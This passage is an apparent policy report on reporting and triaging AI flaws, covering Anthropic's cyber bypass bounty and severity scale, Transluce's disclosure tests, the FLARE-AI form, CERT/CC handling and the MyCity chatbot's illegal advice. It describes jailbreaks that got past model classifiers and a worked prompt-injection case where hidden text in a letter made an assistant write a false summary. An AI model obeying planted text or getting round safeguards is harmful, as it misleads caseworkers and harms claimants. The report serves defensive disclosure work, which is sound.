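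According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report over 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, although the company did not say how many more. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Patching a cross-site scripting flaw seldom makes software less useful, because nobody needs the flaw for legitimate work.

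### Anthropic's open programme for cyber bypasses

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for reports of cyber bypasses on HackerOne, a platform that many companies use to receive vulnerability reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone may submit a report, without payment and without signing a confidentiality agreement. Finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other suppliers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's model safety bounty, by contrast, requires an application and a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider bypasses involving chemical or biological weapons no less serious, so they suspect that the cyber programme is more open because the government's intervention put Anthropic under pressure.

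The programme meets the condition about clear scope unusually well. Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block, such as requests to write ransomware, and what they should let through, such as debugging. It says that getting the model to reveal its system prompt is not a cyber security risk and is out of scope. It has also proposed a shared scale for rating the severity of bypasses. For triage, the company is creating a team to monitor its main channels for bypass reports around the clock, and it has promised to notify the government of significant bypasses. This gives officials a regular source of information, so they should depend less on what a chief executive mentions on a call.

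The programme covers only some of the workarounds that a public body may want reported. It applies to Fable 5, but an agency's assistant may run on a different Claude model. Suppose someone gets a benefits chatbot to write a phishing email. If the email delivers malware, Fable 5's classifiers should block the request. If it only tricks the reader into sending money, it counts as fraud without a cyber element, which those classifiers do not cover. The agency may care just as much about the second email, especially if it appears to come from the government. The agency may also have its own safeguards, such as an instruction never to give legal advice, and no supplier's programme will cover ways around those.

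### Transluce's two categories

Anthropic drew its line around one model and one field. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from August 2026, contains a more general way to decide which bypasses belong with security flaws. Transluce is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, so it wrote the policy from the finder's side, to settle what it tells suppliers before it publishes. It treats a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if the flaw passes three tests:

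1. The flaw is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
2. Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
3. A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Traditional security flaws generally pass. In Transluce's view, a "small minority" of weaknesses in safeguards also pass: those tied to grave dangers such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and universal bypasses that people could use for such purposes. Everything else is a behavioural flaw, including most bypasses and problems such as flattery, manipulation and hate speech.

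Transluce generally reports a security vulnerability to the supplier first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce usually delays publication by no more than 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the supplier is trying in good faith to fix the problem. For behavioural flaws, it decides case by case whether to notify the supplier, considering whether the supplier is likely to fix the problem in time and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. For example, few attackers gain anything from learning that a chatbot flatters its users, but people choosing a chatbot might want to know.

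Applying the tests to the Amazon report still takes a lot of judgment. Security experts disagreed with the government about whether the behaviour was undesirable, so the report arguably fails the first test. It fails the second if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same. It passes the third, though with more blocked requests. Transluce would probably have called the behaviour a behavioural flaw, but the US government treated it as a threat to national security.

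Read strictly, the third test could also exclude the bypasses that Transluce most wants in the category for the gravest cases. Anthropic believes that no supplier can make a model fully resistant to bypasses, so a universal bypass might have no real fix. Transluce presumably means a fix for the particular technique, such as Anthropic's new classifier. A public body that adopts the tests should state that such a fix is enough, because otherwise a supplier could avoid the 60-day limit by arguing that the problem is unsolvable.

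### Limits of bypass reporting

The NCSC and AISI cautioned that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer or more secure. In Anthropic's automated tests, which used mostly simple tasks, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the earlier Opus 4.8, SC Media reported. Fable 5's stronger safeguards made that difference, and the bounty only helped to measure it. Bounty participants also made 100,000 attempts without finding everything, and Amazon's researchers had a new finding within days of the launch. A public body should not treat a lack of findings from a supplier's bounty as proof that a model is safe to deploy.

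A bypass that a supplier has blocked may also work again on the next model, or after a small change in wording. 0DIN tests each new model against techniques that worked on earlier ones, and it had eleven that worked on Fable 5 before the withdrawal. 0DIN runs a bounty business, so it has a reason to stress such numbers, and all eleven may be minor, since Anthropic put every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in that category. Still, if a triage team closed a report as remediated, the label would be accurate only for the model version it tested. An agency that moves its assistant to a new model would have to retest the bypasses in old reports.

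Some bypasses also work on several suppliers' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal bypasses "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs" and urges organisations to decide whether they will accept AI findings before the volume of reports forces them to. Most public bodies have not yet decided. An agency could reasonably accept bypass reports, check them against its own service and forward the serious ones, without promising a repair.

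Even a generous policy of this kind would not cover the wrong tax deadline, because the person who received it did not get around a safeguard. Nor would it cover a benefits assistant that gives worse answers to people who write in poor English, or one that responds callously to a user in distress. Transluce would class these as behavioural flaws and decide case by case whether to tell the supplier. A citizen who notices such a flaw has no similar policy to follow and could not report it to a programme for bypasses.

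## The view that every kind of AI flaw should enter one shared system

Some researchers want a single reporting system for flaws in every supplier's AI. It would accept reports of an AI service giving the wrong tax deadline, or a benefits assistant giving worse answers to people who write in poor English, as well as everything the narrower policies already cover. A finder would not have to decide whether a problem counts as a security matter, or fill in a separate form for each company whose model might be affected. The main argument for sharing reports is that some flaws appear in many products at once. If a finder tells only one supplier about such a flaw, the others may stay exposed for months without knowing it.

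### From a model's stated purpose to a standard report

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, observed that people report harm from AI in an ad hoc way, while software security has a well-established process. They proposed an equivalent for machine-learning models, called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so nobody has to show that an attacker was involved. For example, if a tax authority says its assistant gives correct filing dates, a wrong date is a flaw but a refusal to write a poem is not.

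This definition works only if someone has published a usable statement of what the model is for. If a supplier describes its model as a general-purpose assistant, finders have very little to compare an answer with. A supplier could also narrow the description so that fewer problems count as flaws. Deploying bodies can more easily write a usable statement, because they usually set up an assistant for a particular job.

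*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-scale trial of the approach at the 2024 DEF CON hacker convention. Participants received a document stating the model's intent and scope, and had to support their reports with statistics. An independent panel settled disputes. Requiring statistics deals with a problem met by Google's staff, who could not tell whether a model misbehaved once in a hundred attempts or never. But a member of the public who reports a wrong tax deadline is unlikely to have repeated the question enough times to provide statistics.

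A workshop in 2024 led to a broader plan, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. The plan called for a standard flaw report, legal wording that suppliers could adopt to protect good-faith researchers, rewards for finding flaws, and a central body to coordinate disclosure, according to Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025). At the time, people who found flaws tended either to email the developer and hear nothing more, or to shame the company on social media. Shayne Longpre, the lead author, said neither approach ensured that the flaw would be fixed, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*.

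### What existing reporting systems ask for

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is the working version of this plan. Before designing it, Longpre and several of the same researchers compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four were run by or for suppliers (one for Anthropic, one for Google and two for OpenAI). The others included the CERT/CC and CISA reporting forms, the 0DIN bounty programme, several public AI incident databases and an OECD reporting framework.

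| What the survey looked at | Finding |
|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | 3 of the 12 systems allow them |
| A route to public disclosure | 9 of the 12 have one |
| Sharing or coordination with other organisations | 8 of the 12 do this |
| Length of the form | From 7 fields (OpenAI's security form) to 53 (the form run by MITRE, a US non-profit) |
| Guidance on child sexual abuse material | 1 of the 12 gives it |

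The last of these matters because a finder can break the law just by possessing or submitting the evidence. Longpre and colleagues also found that only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to. Organisations that receive reports said they needed this information to decide which reports to handle first.

Suppliers also wanted more detail about the system. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or other companies' products. To repair a flaw, a supplier needs to know which model and version were involved, how the person reached it and where they were. Most forms collect only the model's name, which a person using a government assistant may not know.

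The anonymity figure depends partly on which form represents each organisation. For CISA, the survey used a form for reporting security incidents, which does not allow anonymous reports. But CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* directed people with vulnerability reports to a CERT/CC platform that did. The survey has a larger gap for public services, since none of the 12 systems is a form that an organisation uses to collect reports of mistakes by the AI assistant on its website.

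The same gap appears in the consultation. Between June and August 2025, the researchers sought advice from 49 experts in 32 organisations. The two largest groups were academics, with 14 people, and AI developers, with nine. CISA sent one person, but nobody represented a council or ministry that runs a public assistant.

Finders wanted a short form because a long one would put people off, but the organisations that receive reports wanted more information. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and asked for an "unknown" option for details they could not supply. Academics pointed out that a problem can look minor for one person and be severe across society, so the form now has separate questions about the effects on individuals and on society. For example, one person who gets the wrong tax deadline may lose a small sum to a late-filing penalty,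 but thousands of people may have asked the same question.

### How the FLARE-AI form works

The form has eight steps and starts with three yes/no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the finder answers yes to the question about abuse material, the form directs them to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report. Otherwise, the answers about harm and intent sort the report into one of four types. For government assistants, the types would work roughly like this:

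| | Someone with bad intent could use the flaw | Bad intent plays no part |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm has occurred** | *Security incident:* hidden text in a planning application has made a council overlook objections | *Real-world incident:* someone has paid a penalty after relying on the wrong tax deadline |
| **No harm yet** | *Vulnerability:* a tester finds that hidden text can change the assistant's summaries | *Hazard:* someone notices the wrong deadline before relying on it |

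Under this scheme, someone can report the wrong deadline without knowing what a vulnerability is. The scheme works less well for the planning officer who sees a poor summary and has no reason to suspect the applicant. The officer may say that no bad intent was involved, and the form then omits its questions about attackers and labels the report a hazard. This is still better than a policy that excludes the report, but the recipient would have to notice that the label could be wrong.

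After the opening questions, the finder sees only the fields that fit the case. Six are compulsory, but a finder can complete up to 30. The optional fields include how to reproduce the flaw, when the finder plans to publish, and a session identifier that lets the supplier look up its own logs. Once the finder has chosen an AI system, the form shows links to the policies that the behaviour may have violated. This field was originally called "policy violations", but the researchers changed it to "potential policy violations" because the first wording seemed to imply that the finder had done something wrong.

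The form then produces a report in JSON-LD, a text format that labels each piece of information so that software can read it. In one example from Longpre and colleagues, the finder used OpenAI's programming interface to recover parts of models that the company meant to keep secret. In the report, the severity is "high", the prevalence is "uncommon", and the finder intends to publish within 30 days. A recipient's software can sort or forward such a report without anyone retyping it. Software can also convert it into the formats that CERT/CC and other organisations use.

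In the last step, the finder downloads the report and chooses who should receive it. The form suggests recipients based on the finder's answers. For a flaw in a named model, it suggests the developer and relevant coordinators and databases. Finders can also keep the report to themselves or send it on their own. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations through their existing forms could take a day or more.

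Most of that time saving is still to come. When Zhu and her colleagues released FLARE-AI on July 1, 2026, they described it as a demo that delivered reports only to the few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it listed suitable recipients and produced a file for the finder to send.

### What CERT/CC does with a report

One of the routes leads to VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, where CERT/CC, finders and suppliers discuss cases. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff from CERT/CC and the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), part of the same institute, then review the report. If they think the flaw warrants it, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, suppliers and integrators. They can also assign a CVE number and publish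 a vulnerability note, so that other companies and users learn about the flaw.

Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT and advised the FLARE-AI project, said a finder may spot a problem in one model without checking whether others share it. Her staff can check across suppliers and contact integrators. Contacting integrators is useful for government assistants because FLARE-AI's list of recipients consists mainly of developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases.

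CERT/CC had coordinated machine-learning vulnerabilities before, and Householder and colleagues documented the lessons in 2024. Longpre and colleagues report that CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE have begun to bring such flaws into their usual procedures, and explain why those procedures are hard to apply. A model that someone has exploited may not be clearly different from one that nobody has. People who use a model over the internet often cannot tell which version they are using, and may be unable to reproduce a flaw after the supplier changes something.

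CERT/CC says a finder can expect a response within three days, but the finder needs a VINCE account to follow the case or talk to suppliers. They can open one after sending the report if they use the same email address. CISA advises people who want to stay anonymous to register with an email address and username that do not identify them, although this limits their part in the discussion. Suppliers also need an account to see the reports that CERT/CC shares, and a small firm that connected a council's assistant to a model may never have heard of VINCE.

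Short reports may cause another delay. According to the survey, CERT/CC's own form has 13 compulsory fields and FLARE-AI's has six. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will have to ask the finder for more information, which they cannot do if the finder left no contact details.

The route has also become more complicated since FLARE-AI's release. According to a notice on CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA would launch its own platform, VINCE-NT, on September 17, 2026. After November 17, people who wanted CISA to act on a report would have to submit it there, while reports sent through the older VINCE would still go to CERT/CC. Unless FLARE-AI also connects to VINCE-NT, a finder who picks VINCE expecting CISA to see the report may be mistaken.

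CERT/CC's methods suit a weakness that many products share, because there are several suppliers to warn and a CVE number helps them track it. The methods would help little when an assistant gives the wrong tax deadline. The cause may be a badly worded instruction in that assistant alone, in which case there is nobody else to notify, and CERT/CC's staff would probably decide that the report did not need coordination. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, but its best-developed route is for the kinds that security teams already handle.

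### A clearinghouse for safeguard bypasses

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an organisation that does more than deliver reports. In August 2026 they proposed an independent clearinghouse for safeguard bypasses, with four functions:

1. *Take in reports.* It would accept them from users and outside researchers all year round, after checking who the finders are.
2. *Grade them.* It would rate every bypass on one scale, written with help from the leading suppliers, and ask specialists to check the most dangerous outputs.
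3. *Coordinate the repair and the disclosure.* It would notify all affected suppliers and the relevant government bodies simultaneously, under an embargo long enough for a fix. It would also help suppliers to share their defences.
4. *Reward finders and publish results.* After the embargo, finders could publish under their own names and receive a bounty. The clearinghouse would release statistics on how often people bypass each model, how serious the bypasses are and how long the repairs take.

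This proposal covers fewer kinds of flaw than FLARE-AI but gives the intermediary much more to do. FLARE-AI leaves each recipient to judge how serious a report is. Suppliers now grade bypasses of their own models, often on unpublished scales, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages them to choose low ratings. An outside grade would have been useful in June 2026, when Anthropic considered the Fable 5 bypass minor and the US government treated it as a threat to national security. It would have given both sides the same assessment to argue about, although the government might have ignored it.

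The published statistics would also help a public body choose a model. At present it has to rely largely on each supplier's own account of its safeguards, and suppliers do not all measure the same things.

The clearinghouse's independence would be harder to achieve than the proposal suggests, because the suppliers it grades would help write the grading scale and pay for the bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite as their model CERT/CC, which CISA sponsors, but they do not explain who would pay the clearinghouse's staff. Checking finders' identities would help keep dangerous material away from people who want to misuse it, but it could discourage someone who found a bypass by accident and wants to stay anonymous.

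### The cost of accepting everything

If a system accepts every kind of flaw, whoever receives the reports has to sort them. Longpre and colleagues chose a wide scope because it misses fewer real problems, and they rely on the form's questions for the first part of the sorting. The recipient can use the answers to separate reports about attackers from reports about mistakes, but not to tell whether a report is true.

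Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence PBC, thinks the system could be useful. But she told Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, that such schemes have to handle a large number of reports, many of which may not be serious, and need the backing of credible and authoritative organisations. Security researchers who tested the form warned that people might send many reports of the same flaw with slightly different prompts. They suggested software that recognises reports with similar meanings, because a search for identical wording would miss most of these duplicates.

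Reporting programmes for ordinary software have already been flooded. In August 2026 Apple capped open bug-bounty reports after unvalidated findings from AI tools overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*. Google has stopped taking reports about its open-source software for a similar reason. Both programmes offered rewards, which attract speculative reports. FLARE-AI pays nothing, but it lets a finder send one report to many recipients. If 100 people each send an unfounded report to ten organisations, staff have 1,000 reports to assess. An AI tool could probably fill in the form as easily as a person.

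Longpre and colleagues warn that machine-readable reports may favour large organisations, which have the resources to connect them to their own systems. A big supplier can have software read the file, check for duplicates and send it to the right team. A council with a two-person digital team would receive a file that is hard to read without such software, although it could ask for a plain version.

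Someone also has to decide what counts as a flaw. FLARE-AI's definition includes violations of an "explicit or implicit policy". The word "implicit" lets people report harms that a supplier forgot or declined to mention. This is an advantage over the definition Cattell and colleagues proposed in 2024.

People can dispute what counts as a flaw because they disagree about what an assistant ought to do. One user may report a benefits assistant as biased because it will not criticise government policy, while another would report it if it did. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their categories reflect particular views of risk, which others may not share.

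A central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, so the finder and the chosen recipients hold the sensitive details. The clearinghouse would be a much more attractive target, since it would hold working bypasses for several companies' models and might host shared data for training their defences. But because FLARE-AI keeps no central record, nobody can look through all the reports and see that 40 people in different towns have described the same fault, unless all 40 chose the same database as a recipient.

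### Taking part is voluntary

Suppliers can ignore a FLARE-AI report just as they can ignore an email. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google advised on the design, and several of the organisations consulted have promised to connect their systems, but advising on the design does not commit a company to repairing anything. Suppliers also have reasons to stay away, because they compete with one another and because a written record that a company knew about a dangerous flaw could help someone who later sues it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think pressure from regulators gives suppliers a growing reason to take part, though they too describe FLARE-AI as an early project that depends on companies choosing to do so.

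Other groups are also building shared systems. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on a Shared AI Findings Exchange, through which organisations could learn confidentially from AI security incidents. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that the exchange had no formal safe harbour for companies that disclose damaging details. Its supporters are counting on the security industry's habit of sharing threat information. The exchange deals with incidents at companies, so it would not replace a form for the public, but a supplier may not want to staff both.

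A bill in the US Congress could give the idea official backing. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the standards agency NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws and set up a national database or adapt an existing one. The bill's definition of a flaw is almost word for word FLARE-AI's, and Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI group were consulted on the bill. The sponsors describe a narrower scheme in the Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, presenting it as a way for developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models.

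FLARE-AI is not built for legally required reports. It does not prepare submissions for the EU AI Office or national authorities, so a company with a legal duty to report an incident would have to do so separately. Some organisations that receive FLARE-AI reports can forward them to the authorities through their own channels.

Nobody has yet shown that the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues list both the reporting rate and the efficiency of triage as subjects for future research. They fixed confusing terms and missing options found in sessions with security researchers, but the participants were experts reporting flaws they already understood. The developers do not appear to have published any usage figures since the July launch.

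They also defer the problem of flaws that spread from a supplier's model into products built on it, which include most government assistants. A public body could still use the parts that already work by adding the questions about harm and intent to its own form and recording the model version automatically. A citizen reporting a wrong tax deadline would then not need to know whose model produced it.

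## Whether reports about outputs can be triaged

Someone at the public body would still have to find out whether the deadline was wrong, how many people had received it and who could correct it. Supporters of a policy limited to security flaws doubt that a triage team can do this for a model's answers. People who want a wider policy have to show that a team can, because a public body gains little from accepting reports it cannot sort.

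### A procedure for the deploying body

A deploying body could put reports about code and reports about answers through the same eight steps:

1. *Preserve the evidence.* Stop the service from deleting the conversation. Record the time, the model version, the settings and instructions in force, how the person reached the assistant, and which passages the search gave the model. Keep any document involved as the original file, because a screenshot loses hidden text.
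2. *Check for illegal material.* If the conversation may contain child sexual abuse material, nobody should copy it, forward it or try to produce it again. Restrict access and contact the police or the national hotline.
3. *Ask whether the fault needs an attacker.* Look for planted instructions in everything the model read, including documents that the user did not write.
4. *Ask what data or actions the fault exposes.* If a stranger could read someone's records, or make the assistant change a record or send a message, switch that feature off straight away.
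5. *Find the layer at fault.* Compare the answer with the passages the model received, then compare those passages with the current published page.
6. *Reproduce the fault* in new conversations, with the recorded version, settings and access route.
7. *Grade it* by the harm it can do in this particular service.
8. *Assign it* to one named owner with a deadline, even if a supplier has to make the repair, and tell the finder.

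Reproducing an intermittent fault can take days, so the team should decide what to switch off before trying to reproduce it. The team can safely block the deletion of a conversation before checking for illegal material, because this makes no new copy. FLARE-AI's form has a question about whether the finder thinks anyone meant harm. The answer is a useful start, but somebody still has to look at the document.

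Most of the diagnosis is reading logs. If the search gave the model a passage with the right tax deadline and the answer contained a different date, the error came from the model. If the passage had the wrong date, the analyst checks whether the published page has it too. The analyst can do this without knowing tax law. Once the logs rule out an attacker, the report can go to the people who wrote the guidance, who can usually tell quickly whether the answer is right.

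This answers part of the practical case for a narrow policy, but only at bodies that can access their logs. The Department for Business and Trade controls the area where Microsoft stores the department's webchat transcripts, so it could follow the procedure. A council whose integrator holds the logs would have to ask for them, and might have only the finder's screenshot until they arrived.

### Reproducing a fault that comes and goes

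The number of attempts Google's staff would have needed to tell a rare fault from a mistaken report depends on how often the fault appears. If it appears in a fraction *p* of answers, each try misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* separate tries all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| How often the fault appears | Chance of seeing it in 10 tries | Chance of seeing it in 50 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
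|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of answers | 65% | 99% | 29 |
| 2% of answers | 18% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% of answers | 10% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% of answers | 1% | 5% | 2,995 |

An analyst who asks a chatbot the same question ten times and gets ten good answers has learned very little about whether it has a fault that appears 2% of the time. Even in 50 attempts, there is a 36% chance that such a fault won't appear. It may still matter a great deal, because if 10,000 people ask the question, about 200 of them will get the wrong answer.

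A team that closes such a report as "not reproduced" should add the number of tries and the version tested, for example "not seen in 149 tries on the October version". It should also keep the report, so that a second one like it reopens the case. The UK NCSC's four closing labels do not include "not reproduced", and the nearest, "not applicable", would lead the finder to think there had never been a problem. Clean tries also don't prove that a repair worked. If a fault appeared 2% of the time and the team runs 50 tries after a change, there is a 36% chance that all 50 will be clean even if the change did nothing.

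The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that the rate stays the same. Several things can break those assumptions:

- *The model version.* A supplier may have replaced the model since the finder used it, in which case the team is measuring a different rate.
- *The settings.* Developers can often control how much chance enters a model's choice of words. With chance turned down to nothing, 149 identical questions may produce 149 identical answers, and the team has to vary the wording instead.
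- *The access route.* A supplier that tests the bare model through its own interface leaves out the agency's instructions and documents. It may fail to reproduce a fault that claimants see every day.
- *Earlier messages.* A finder may have asked the question at the end of a long conversation that affected the answer.

A script can send 149 questions with little effort, but the answers must then be judged. Software can check whether all 149 replies give the right date. If the replies are to a user in distress, people would have to read every one, and they might disagree about which were callous.

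Reports of bias are even harder to triage, because no single answer can show that an assistant treats one group worse than another. Suppose a benefits assistant gets 10% of questions wrong when they are written in standard English, and 15% wrong when the same questions are written in poor English. A team would need nearly 700 questions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A triage team could not do this for every report, but it could sensibly use the reports to decide which tests to commission.

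### Three ways to grade severity

Security teams have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10. The score depends mainly on how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how much damage it does to confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS gives suppliers and security teams a shared way to describe severity, but it is a poor guide to what to repair first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research which found that choosing which flaws to repair by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random. The score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected system is open to the public.

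CISA's directive BOD 26-04 replaced federal repair deadlines based on CVSS with the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), according to Resilient Cyber. SSVC is a decision tree. In CISA's version, an analyst considers whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether attackers could automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how much it would affect the organisation's work and public well-being. The result is a decision about how soon to act, which is closer to what a triage team needs than a numerical score is.

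For safeguard bypasses, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic bases the score on four criteria:

- *Capability gain:* how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the useful parts.
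- *Breadth of capability gain:* how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponisation:* how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, for someone who already has it.
- *Discoverability:* how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps confidential, scores 0.

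The sum gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders can raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if no repair is likely soon, for instance, or if the bypass is more dangerous when combined with another. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0.

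*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of the published examples, one from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a simple database attack taken from common tutorials is rated CJS-0. Anthropic also imagines a bypass that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used software library. The bypass would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same bypass would score zero today.

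A CJS grade can therefore go out of date. It falls as other tools catch up, and it can rise when a finder publishes a previously confidential technique. A body that keeps old bypass reports should record the date of each grade and check the grade again when an embargo ends.

The scale also does not account for where the model is used, a problem the NCSC and AISI had already raised. Graders are not allowed to lower a CJS level, so a council could not lower the level of a bypass because its assistant only answers questions about bin collections. The council would do better to record the supplier's grade of the technique and its own priority separately.

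| Scheme | What it grades | Result | What it misses in a faulty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How easily an attacker can use a flaw, and the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability | A score from 0 to 10 | A plain mistake does no damage of these kinds, however many people rely on it |
| SSVC (CISA's version) | Exploitation, automation, the attacker's control, and effects on the organisation and the public | A decision about how soon to act | Most of the tree assumes an attacker; effects on the public are the most useful part |
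| CJS | What a bypass gives an attacker, and how easily | A level from CJS-0 to CJS-4 | A wrong answer gives an attacker nothing, so scoring stops at CJS-0 |

Newer schemes have the same bias towards attackers. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a system that grades bypasses by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a draft from the software security group OWASP, covers model manipulation, poisoned training data and misaligned agents, Resilient Cyber reports, but it is still a scheme for security risks.

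The deploying body can estimate the harm from a faulty output more directly. It can multiply the number of people who ask the question by the error rate, then consider what each person affected could lose and whether they could get it back. Neither CVSS nor the CJS scale includes a calculation like this, although a public body usually has the figures for it.

Whoever grades a report may have a reason to grade it low. To limit this among suppliers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish their grading criteria and let finders appeal to an independent expert. Senior managers would have to sign off any decision to overrule the expert, and the published statistics would include it. An agency that has just launched an assistant with a ministerial speech is under similar pressure, so letting finders appeal to someone outside the assistant's team would be useful too.

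### Four reports in one morning

Suppose a benefits agency runs an assistant on a supplier's model. Claimants use it on the agency's website, and caseworkers use it to summarise letters. One morning the agency's triage team works through four new reports.

| Report | What the team finds | Owner | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary security flaw:* a claimant changed a number in the page address and saw a stranger's saved conversation | It works every time and exposes personal data | The agency's web team | First: switch off saved conversations within the hour |
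| *Prompt injection:* the summary of a landlord's letter claims that the tenant has moved out, but the letter does not mention it | White text in the original file tells the assistant to write this; 31 of 50 tries repeat it | The integrator, which can strip out hidden text; the agency's security team runs the case | Second: stop summarising outside documents the same day |
| *Faulty output:* the assistant gave a claimant two months to appeal, when the limit is one | 3 wrong answers in 150 tries; the search sometimes picks an outdated page | The agency's assistant team, which controls the search | Third: show the correct limit beside the chat window that day and repair the search within a week |
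| *Safeguard bypass:* a user got a phishing email by calling the request a training exercise | It works in 9 of 10 tries, but other chatbots write similar emails and the assistant cannot send any | The assistant team, which can tighten the instructions and forward the technique to the supplier | Fourth: resolve within a month |

The faulty output ranks above the bypass because it affects so many claimants. If 20,000 claimants a month ask about appeals and the assistant gets 2% of its answers wrong, it gives 400 of them the wrong time limit, and someone who misses an appeal may lose income permanently. A team that always ranked security reports above complaints about answers would get this order wrong. If the assistant could send emails from the agency's address, however, the bypass would rank second or even first.

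The team nearly missed the wrong appeal limit. Its first 50 tries all gave the right answer, and it found the three errors only because it had decided in advance to run 150. The planted text was also easy to miss, since the caseworker had complained only about a bad summary, but the team found it because the agency asks for the original file. The team then had to look for other letters containing the same text, and for any claimant whose payments had stopped because of a false summary.

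The owners would be the hardest part of the example to copy, because the agency has control of the search and a responsive integrator, and many public bodies have neither.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot that used more than 2,000 of the city's web pages to answer business owners' questions. On March 29, 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY published the results of their tests. The chatbot had told businesses that they could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It had also told landlords that they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal there except in rare circumstances, and it had failed to give the correct minimum wage.

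These reports were well suited to triage. The journalists had asked plain questions and checked the answers against city law. The errors appeared without an attacker or special access. The harm was easy to see, and some of it would have fallen on people who never used the chatbot, such as a waiter whose employer kept the tips.

Several organisations had a part in the service. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) ran the wider MyCity portal with about 50 outside suppliers, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). Nuvalence, a software company, had worked on the chatbot with the city's small business department, and the chatbot used Microsoft's AI service. Outsiders could not tell whether the fault lay in the web pages, the search, the instructions or the model.

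The mayor, Eric Adams, acknowledged the problems the following week. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) quotes him as saying, "We took the whole story and we gave it over to the team." *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the city left the chatbot online. An OTI spokesperson told Engadget (2024) that the site had already given thousands of people accurate answers and had a feedback option to help improve it. So a newspaper story got the mayor's attention, even though the city had the kind of in-product channel that Google recommends.

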